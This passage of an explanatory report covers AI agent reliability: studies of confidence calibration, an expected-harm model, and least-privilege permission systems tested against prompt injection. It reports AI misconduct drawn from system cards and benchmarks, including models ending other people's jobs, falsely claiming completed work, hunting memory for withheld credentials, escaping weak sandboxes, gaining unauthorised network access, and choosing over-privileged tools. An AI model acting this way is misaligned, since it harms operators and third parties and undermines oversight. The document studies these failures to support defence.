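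Discrimination is therefore more useful for deciding when an agent should stop and ask. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent B scores 1, while Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

#### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both qualities as part of a wider study at Princeton University. The first version, from February, covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the final version covers 15. The researchers gave agents 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail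 at random. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

In *New Paper*, published in February, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan found that predictability, which covers calibration and discrimination, was the agents' weakest area. On one of the benchmarks, most models could not tell their correct answers from their wrong ones better than chance.

The final version adds GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and newer Gemini models, and its results are more mixed. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, though Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On the customer-service tasks, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 discriminated well enough for their confidence to help modestly in choosing which results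 to accept.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives combined scores for the 15 agents. Calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Stated confidence differs from actual success by about 7 percentage points on average for the best-calibrated agent and by about 64 for the worst. Discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores only 0.54 on discrimination, tied for the lowest, which means it gave a failure higher confidence than a success nearly half the time.

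That agent is an extreme case. Across all 15 agents, accuracy and discrimination correlate at about 0.5, so more accurate agents tend to be better at recognising their failures. But the five agents with accuracy above 70% have discrimination scores from 0.54 to 0.75, the full range across all 15. A buyer can therefore infer little from a model's high accuracy about how well it recognises its own failures.

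Part of the improvement in calibration may come from accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 95% confidence is off by 75 points when it succeeds on 20% of tasks and by only 15 points when it succeeds on 80%. Its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell which tasks it will complete and which it will fail, is the same in both cases.

The study's evidence is limited, especially for customer service, where the researchers had to drop 24 of the 50 tasks because of errors in the benchmark. It also used one software setup for each benchmark, and other setups might give different results. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictable failures might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%.

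### What agents predict about their own work

Coding agents have shown much larger gaps between predicted and actual success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. It could read the files but not run the tests.

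| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The agent's confidence estimates fell as it worked, but by about as much on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail. An owner who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped both kinds of task. The estimates rose again after the agent finished.

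Seeing a completed solution seems to have made the reviewing agent more confident. In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. Another agent running the same model saw the finished code, called the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work started were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures than those made afterwards, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Even the better discrimination scores were low, from 0.53 to 0.64.

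Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered every estimate by about the same amount, which a user could do with a formula. For the other two models, it lowered estimates more on tasks that had failed. This suggests that the search found real problems, although the differences could also be due to chance. The instruction raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

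The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks put it below 30%. If a company had people check only the work that an agent rated below 70%, most of the failures would have gone unchecked. Asking a different model might not help much. Before work started, all three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

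More capable models tend to judge their chances better than small ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2, the most accurate, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41. But Tmax-9B, another small model, was off by only 22 and 24, so size doesn't explain everything. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but their actual success fell further.

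How overconfidence changes across model generations depends on the developer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested three families of models on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model was overconfident. Anthropic's more capable models were less so, but capability made no consistent difference among OpenAI's and Meta's models. As with prompt injection, the developer's training seems to matter at least as much as general ability. Most of these experiments used models that were at least a generation old by December 2026, and the latest ones may do better.

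Training can improve an agent's ability to predict its own failures, within limits. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. In text-based games, the agents became better at recognising early which tasks they would fail, but not clearly better at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. They lost no skill at the tasks themselves. Results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive because the agents rarely succeeded there.

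Confident errors often occur on easy tasks, where this kind of training would help least. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in staging. A well-calibrated agent could reasonably have given itself a 95% chance of completing it, but that figure would not have reflected the risk of the one request that deleted the database. None of these experiments had an agent report, just before a destructive command, how sure it was that it had the right target.

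## Why total harm can rise as the model improves

A model that makes fewer errors can still do more damage in total if people use it more, give it wider access and watch it less. Anthropic made this argument in its April 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour came closest to what the company intended, but judged that the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

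Anthropic compared a more capable model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote parts of the mountain. A more capable model can likewise do more damage when it misunderstands a request. It often chooses methods that an ordinary user would find hard to follow. It can also work productively with wider access and fewer interruptions, which gives users a reason to supervise it less.

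Mythos Preview proved so reliable in early use that Anthropic staff often gave it wider access than earlier models and checked on it less. They then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but that when it did, the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with less capable models.

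This is a developer's judgement of risk rather than a measurement of harm. Anthropic's summary of the incidents includes neither the damage they caused nor a comparable count for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, so outsiders cannot check whether total harm rose. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". That rating covers an AI tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions and excludes honest mistakes, although the argument applies to those too.

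Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, criticize the comparison, arguing that a climber chooses the mountain, while most people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. That is true of the dental clinics in the earlier example, which never chose to use an agent. The comparison fits the agent's operator better, because the operator decides how hard a climb to attempt.

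### What later system cards report

Later models have not so clearly combined better alignment with greater risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the company's most capable model yet as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. It also said that making Fable 5 generally available had created new ways for harm to arise. The card first called the alignment risk "low", which Anthropic later corrected to "very low".

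The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 followed the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated its alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Claude Opus 5's risk was again rated very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, according to the rating quoted in *Claude Opus 5* by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after a series of security incidents, though Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet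 access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These ratings cover catastrophic harm from misaligned models, so they are only a rough guide to everyday losses such as a deleted database.

### The terms of expected harm

The average loss an agent causes over some period can be written as

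H = N × p × (1 − d) × s × (1 − u)

- **N** is the number of actions the agent takes in the period.
- **p** is the error rate, the share of those actions that are wrong in a way that could do damage.
- **d** is the share of errors that a person, another model or ordinary software catches before they take effect. The rest, 1 − d, get through.
- **s** is the average damage from an error that gets through, before anybody repairs it. It depends on what the agent's access puts within reach. It is smaller than the blast radius, but wider access usually raises both.
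- **u** is the share of the damage that somebody later undoes, for example by restoring a backup.

A guide's caution lowers p, but leading harder climbs raises s and leading more of them raises N. Tests of a model's reliability mostly measure p, while the operator has more control over the other four terms.

Suppose a company replaces its agent's model with one that makes errors a tenth as often. Because it makes fewer errors, staff give it ten times as much work, connect it to production systems and review its actions less. The figures below are invented and cover one month. In the last column, the company keeps the new model and the extra work but restores the old, narrower access.

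| | Old model | New model, wide access | New model, old access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (N) | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Errors made | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share caught (d) | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average damage (s) | $200 | $5,000 | $200 |
| Share undone (u) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected harm (H)** | **$200** | **$9,000** | **$360** |
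| Harm per 1,000 actions | $100 | $450 | $18 |

With wide access, the better model does 45 times as much harm as the weaker one. It has a lower error rate but does more work, so both models make four errors a month. The better model's work is checked less strictly, so 1.8 times as many of its errors get through, and each one does 25 times as much damage.

Access matters most in this example. If the company restored the old level of checking but kept the wide access, expected harm would fall from $9,000 to $5,000. Restoring the old access instead would cut it to $360, with the new model still doing ten times as much work as the old one.

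An upgrade can be worthwhile even if total harm rises, because H leaves out the benefits. If each action were worth $1, the company would gain $1,800 a month after losses with the old model, $11,000 with the new model and wide access, and $19,640 with the new model and the old access, provided the agent could still do all the work. If some of the work needed production access, the company would have to weigh the value of that work against the extra $8,640 of expected harm.

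### Why people may catch fewer errors

In the example, d falls from 50% to 10% as the model becomes more reliable. Research on how people supervise machines gives some reason to expect d to fall, but not by any particular amount.

People who monitor an automatic system often stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. The classic experiment is in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Volunteers using a simple computer flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and handled faults. They also had to notice when the system missed a fault and step in.

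For some volunteers, the system caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers with the constant system noticed only about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose system alternated. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges. They caught nearly all the faults the system missed, whether or not its reliability was constant.

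The volunteers were therefore able to notice the failures, but they missed them when other work competed for their attention and the system gave them no reason to check it. A developer running several agent sessions at once is in a similar position, especially if the agent has behaved the same way for months.

The experiment is limited evidence about agents. It compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not show that people watch less carefully as a system gets better. Even at its most reliable setting, the system missed one fault in eight, which makes it far less reliable than an agent that errs once in 5,000 actions.

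Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a target in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone checking an agent's commands for errors faces a similar search, and a better model makes the errors rarer.

People also trade safety for other things on purpose, which is known as risk compensation. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) argued that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled the expected saving in lives. Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect or none, so safer cars seem to save lives overall.

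Cars may be a poor guide to agents, though. A driver can offset some of the added safety by going faster, but that won't make each crash 25 times as damaging. An agent's owner can increase the possible damage that much by giving the agent a different access token.

A company could reasonably check the new model much less if its access stayed the same. If a check always catches an error, checking one action saves p × s × (1 − u) on average. That is 20 cents with the old model, 2 cents with the new model and the old access, and 50 cents with the new model and wide access. In the last case, errors are ten times rarer than with the old model, but each check is worth two and a half times as much. A reviewer who goes only by how often the agent has been wrong will therefore check less when each check is worth more.

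Even attentive reviewers may find a capable model's errors harder to recognise. In testing, an early version of Mythos Preview sometimes misrepresented its own work, for example by reporting steps it had not completed. Anthropic found that the model's competence made these cases harder to spot in the transcripts, though still detectable.

A company can offset this by improving whatever does the checking. In one set of tests of whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing, Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile upgraded its main monitor from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it was first deployed. The value of d therefore depends on the quality of the monitor as well as on human attention.

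### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that the terms are not independent. Multiplying the average error rate by the average damage gives the right answer only if errors are equally likely on harmless and dangerous actions. Suppose 99% of the new model's actions can do no damage and the other 1% can each do $500,000. The average damage is still $5,000, and if errors are spread evenly, expected harm is still $9,000 a month.

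However, if the model's error rate is ten times lower on the dangerous actions, expected harm falls to about $900. If it is ten times higher on them, perhaps because they come up in unfamiliar tasks, expected harm rises to about $90,000. The overall error rate barely changes in the first case and rises by less than a tenth in the second, so a company needs to know the error rate on dangerous actions separately.

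The average cost of $9,000 a month in the same example can mislead. A dangerous error gets through about once every 28 months and costs $250,000 after repairs, and the other months cost nothing. The company has roughly a 40% chance of going two years without a loss, and during that time the wide access would look free in its records.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for security incidents and found none as severe as the four it already knew about. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system, so four in 481 million understates the danger in a test where it does. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Errors that share a cause like this can occur together, and an average that treats each action as independent will hide that.

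The company may be unable to restore the old access, which the table's last column assumes it can do, because a more capable model may find access that its owner didn't know it had. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs and found credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. With a model like that, s could rise even if nobody changed a setting. An outside tester found that Mythos Preview could escape from sandboxes with known weaknesses, but it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured. The $360 figure assumes that the company's limit on access is as sound as that last sandbox.

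The objection most favourable to better models is that they may notice and repair their own mistakes, which would raise d and u. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. The agent in the personal website case also reported the damage it had done.

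Self-correction would have to be very good to make up for wide access. To bring the new model's expected harm back to $200, the model and its reviewers together would have to catch 98% of errors before they took effect. If they still caught only 10%, somebody would have to undo about 99% of the damage. In Anthropic's own examples, Mythos 5 reported a production release as healthy without checking it sufficiently, and said it had tested work from end to end when it had not. A model also cannot restore data if it has deleted the backups, as happened at PocketOS.

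Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Anthropic had also urged the first outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where its reckless actions could do damage that is hard to reverse.

### When improvement wins

Total harm falls when the error rate drops by a larger factor than the product of the other terms rises. In the example, the amount of work grows by a factor of 10, the share of errors that get through by 1.8, and the average damage by 25, which multiply to 450. The new model would need an error rate below 1 in 225,000 to do less harm than the old one, but its actual rate is 1 in 5,000.

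| What the company wants | Error rate needed with wide access | Error rate needed with old access |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm in total than before | Below 1 in 225,000 | Below 1 in 9,000 |
| Less harm per action than before | Below 1 in 22,500 | Below 1 in 900 |

At 1 in 5,000, the new model meets only the easiest of these conditions, which is to cause less harm per action with the old access. That condition may be the right one for a company that values the extra work. People who bear losses without sharing the gains will care more about total harm.

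The stricter conditions are also hard to verify. By the earlier arithmetic, the company would need about 675,000 actions without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 225,000. At 20,000 actions a month, that would take nearly three years. By contrast, the company can change the agent's access today, and it knows what the old access was.

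## Narrowing what the agent can do

A company can cut an agent's access today, but it first has to work out what each task needs. Usually nobody has done this, so the agent has whatever access its token allows. Researchers have built systems that derive limits from the task and enforce them. They have also tested whether agents keep to modest access when no limits are enforced.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

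Because an agent has no fixed code, nobody can list its permissions in advance, and even a clear request may not show what it needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". At first the agent only needs to find that email. But in it Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the chat service Slack, so the agent also needs to read the inbox and post a message. Limits based only on the user's request would block these later steps, but if any email could add permissions, an attacker could add some by sending one.

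It can also be hard to find a place to enforce a limit. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish "post a comment" from "delete the project". They describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the browser's requests to the website, because those show what each click will do.

A task may not have a single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that two permissions can each be enough for a task and impossible to reduce, even though neither contains the other. For example, a payment service might offer one token for refunds of up to $50 to anyone and another for refunds of any size to one customer. Either would allow a $48 refund to that customer. Which is safer depends on whether the owner is more worried about the agent refunding the wrong customer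 or the wrong amount.

For recurring tasks, an operator can find out by experiment which tools an agent needs. *PRISM* (2026) removes tools from an agent and checks whether it can still finish the task. According to the paper, mainstream systems instead authorise the agent once per session and show it every tool on the connected servers.

### One refund, narrowed at five levels

Suppose a customer received the wrong cake and the bakery's owner tells the agent, "refund order 1234". The order cost $48. The agent's payments token can refund any order, charge saved cards, export the customer list and change the bank account that receives the shop's income.

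A system can reduce this access at five levels, and each row below adds a limit to the ones above it:

| Level | Limit for this task | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Only "look up order" and "refund" | Refunds on any number of orders |
| Allowed calls | One refund, after one lookup | One refund for the wrong order or amount |
| Arguments | Order 1234, at most $48, to the original card | The owner typed the wrong order number |
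| Returned data | The lookup returns only the price, the status and a payment reference | The same, but with little private data to leak |
| Helper agents | A helper that writes the apology gets a name and an email address, and no payment tools | The same, plus a badly worded apology |

The agent ends up with permission for a single call, which can refund up to $48 on order 1234 to the card used to pay for it. The most money it could misdirect is now $48, where before it could have misdirected everything in the shop's payment account.

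An agent with a shell can write its own request to the payment service if it can reach the token. Hiding a tool therefore protects the account only if other software holds the token and sends the requests.

Many products stop after the first level or two. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found that they control which tools an agent has but by default don't check whether each call is authorised. Ordinary access tokens have a similar gap. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) explains that a token's scope typically covers an operation such as "transfer", while the user's task implies something much narrower, such as "transfer $100 to Bob".

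Limits on returned data protect privacy and can also stop an agent's access from growing. A permitted call may return a new key or a link to a shared folder, for example. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) argues that the system should decide separately whether to admit each new resource, because permission to make the call doesn't determine what the agent may do with the result.

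Helper agents need their own limits because the main agent often decides which permissions they receive. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system in which software sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. The main agent proposes each helper's permissions, which must fall within that maximum.

Helpers with narrow permissions can still do a lot in combination. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss this. In the bakery, one helper might be allowed to update customers' payment details and another to send refunds to the details on file. Each permission looks reasonable, but together they let the helpers send money to any account.

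Argument limits only work if the values in them are correct. Suppose the owner had asked for a refund on "Mrs Henderson's last order". If the agent looks up the order number but picks the wrong Henderson, and the system builds the limit from that number, the limit will permit the wrong refund. Argument limits are good at stopping an agent from straying outside its task, as the bakery's agent did when it deleted a storage volume during a domain change. They are much less effective when the agent is confident but wrong about which object the user meant.

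### Systems that derive and enforce the limits

Writing such a policy by hand for every refund would be tedious. Three research systems automate the work in different ways, and all of them use ordinary code for the final check on each call. Christodorescu and colleagues argue against using a model for that check because one that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

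#### Progent

In Progent, a language model writes a policy from the user's request. The policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and the arguments it may take, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. After a tool call, the model may propose a new policy based on what the agent has learned. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately; otherwise, it needs approval.

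For the refund, the first policy could allow looking up and refunding order 1234. Once the lookup returned the price, the model could add a $48 limit, which would take effect without approval because it only removes options. If a note on the order read "also refund order 1190" and the model tried to add that refund to the policy, the solver would classify the change as an expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

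These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was frozen, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this reviewer would have made far fewer decisions than one who approves every call.

#### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do not let a model choose the permissions. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

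minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one chosen scope covering every call

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it allows. Suppose the refund needs one lookup and one refund call. An "orders, read only" scope allows 4 operations, a "refunds" scope allows 3, and a "payments" scope allows 40, including both calls. The two narrow scopes allow 7 operations in total, so the solver chooses them over the broad one.

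MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent lacks, whether for one operation, for the session or permanently. The agent gets a session token that works only with MiniScope, which checks each call and attaches the real credential to those it permits. This would help customers of a service with coarse tokens, such as the bakery's host, because the agent never holds the broad token. But MiniScope takes its permission groups from the service's own scopes, so somebody would have to define narrower groups for the bakery.

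Zhu and colleagues evaluated MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They also asked language models to pick the smallest set of permissions. Commercial models found the best answer 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope made the agent 1–7% slower. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user. The researchers measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the effort for users, but not how often attacks succeeded.

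MiniScope cannot distinguish a refund on order 1234 from one on order 1190 if the same scope covers both. Progent can make that distinction, but it relies on a model to write the correct rule.

#### An audit from November 2026

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has a model write the whole plan before the agent reads anything. The model's only inputs are the system's instructions, the user's request and the list of tools. It lists the tools the task needs, fixes any arguments that the request determines, and sets which steps must come before others. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan in about six microseconds. The plan doesn't change, so text that the agent reads later cannot widen it.

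Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o agent and worked out which calls each version of the audit would have stopped. The results below cover 76 tasks that were not used in the design. An attack counts as successful if its first harmful step would have gone through.

| What the audit checks | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
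|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order of steps | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, except when reading the user's own data | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The audit blocks calls to tools outside the plan and calls made out of order, and it can send a call with an unexpected argument for review. The full audit let 3.3% of attacks through on a stricter count that includes harmless first steps of an attack, such as searching the inbox.

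Most of the protection comes from restricting the tools. Checking the order of steps stops only another 2.3% of attacks, and it nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks that the audit blocks. Exempting calls that only read the user's own data does not reduce the share of attacks stopped, because nearly every attack needs a later step that sends or changes something. The exemption assumes that reading alone does no harm. It did not cover fetching web pages, since an agent can leak data through the address it requests.

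The benefits would probably be smaller with a newer agent. When Shavit tried 20 live attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2, none worked, even without the audit. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 also succeeded less often to begin with, and Progent reduced their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Both tests counted attacks, so neither shows how many honest errors the limits would prevent. A plan for a domain change would leave out the tool for deleting volumes, so the agent couldn't use it for any reason. But 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans left the arguments open, often because the request didn't determine them. If the owner had asked the agent to delete an old volume, a plan with open arguments would have let it delete the wrong one.

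### Credentials that last as long as the task

The bakery can apply the same limits to the credential. A payment service could issue a token that covers refunds on order 1234 and expires after ten minutes. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* notes that OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens, already has most of the features this requires. A token can name the one service that should accept it. An agent can exchange one token for another that records whom the agent is acting for. A request for a token can also describe in detail what the token should authorise. These features are available only if the service supports them.

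In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for issuing credentials per task because an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains and then left it in a file. If the token had expired when that job was done, the agent that later found it could not have used it to delete the database. *CreepScope* (2026) likewise distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping access small throughout its lifetime.

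Expiry limits how long an agent has access but doesn't reduce what it can access. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a ten-minute token for the whole account would still have allowed it.

Short-lived credentials also have to change as the agent's task changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. With an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues, but its next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

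Under their proposal, the agent would keep a small baseline of access and lease more when a task required it. Each lease would use up part of a budget, and the agent would see the price before choosing. Prices would rise as a session approached a forbidden combination: reading untrusted content, holding sensitive data, and being able to change things or send data out. If a session already had a share φ of the three properties, the price would be multiplied by

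1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system would refuse the third at any price. Nobody has tested the scheme yet, and the proposal leaves open whether agents would use the prices sensibly.

### Whether agents limit themselves

Inside any enforced limit, the agent still chooses which tools to use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models would choose tools with lower privileges. They wrote 544 scenarios across eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needed. Two models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so the agent never needed one with extra privileges. One of the two checking models, GPT-5.2, was also among the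 11 tested.

The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call would have worked. The powerful tools worked on the first call. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns, before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst were two small open models, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. The other four were MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

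Tool failures caused most of the over-privileged choices in the better models. GPT-5.2 made such a choice in 53 scenarios, five times as its first move, 13 times after trying one ordinary tool, and 35 times after trying two. In one scenario, the small model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. When the ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, instead of retrying, the model used an administrator's tool that skipped the usual checks.

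The PocketOS agent behaved similarly when it looked for a token after a credential mismatch. Narrowing access can also cause setbacks, because some of the agent's calls will be refused. The benchmark used temporary faults rather than refusals, so it doesn't show how often an agent would respond to a refusal by looking for another route. It does give operators a reason to remove broader credentials from the agent's reach before they start refusing calls.

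#### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to stop agents choosing tools with more privileges than the task required. Training models to refuse harmful requests barely helped. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and another model's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool helped more, though the effect weakened once ordinary tools began to fail.

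Training aimed at the problem worked best. The researchers first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for choosing a powerful one too early. Over-privileged choices by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, instead trained a small model in working software environments. Cases of excess authority fell by 7 percentage points across 400 tasks, and Tu and Tu concluded that such training does not replace permission checks and sandboxes.

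In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the same 544 scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". They tested eight models with the label, with an instruction to use the least privilege, with both, and with neither. They also recorded how often each model finished the task without using a powerful tool ("safe completion" in the table).

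| Model | Over-privileged, no help | Over-privileged, label and instruction | Safe completion, no help | Safe completion, label and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
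| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The label alone reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19 percentage points. A control label that gave each tool's typical response time did not reduce them for any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege, not the extra text. Labels with 30% of their values replaced at random kept most of the effect in the two models tested.

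However, the label alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. When asked to publish an article, Qwen3.5-397B normally tried one ordinary tool and then switched to a powerful one. With the label, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful one, by which point the benchmark no longer counts its use as over-privileged. With both the label and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

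#### Whether stronger models chose better

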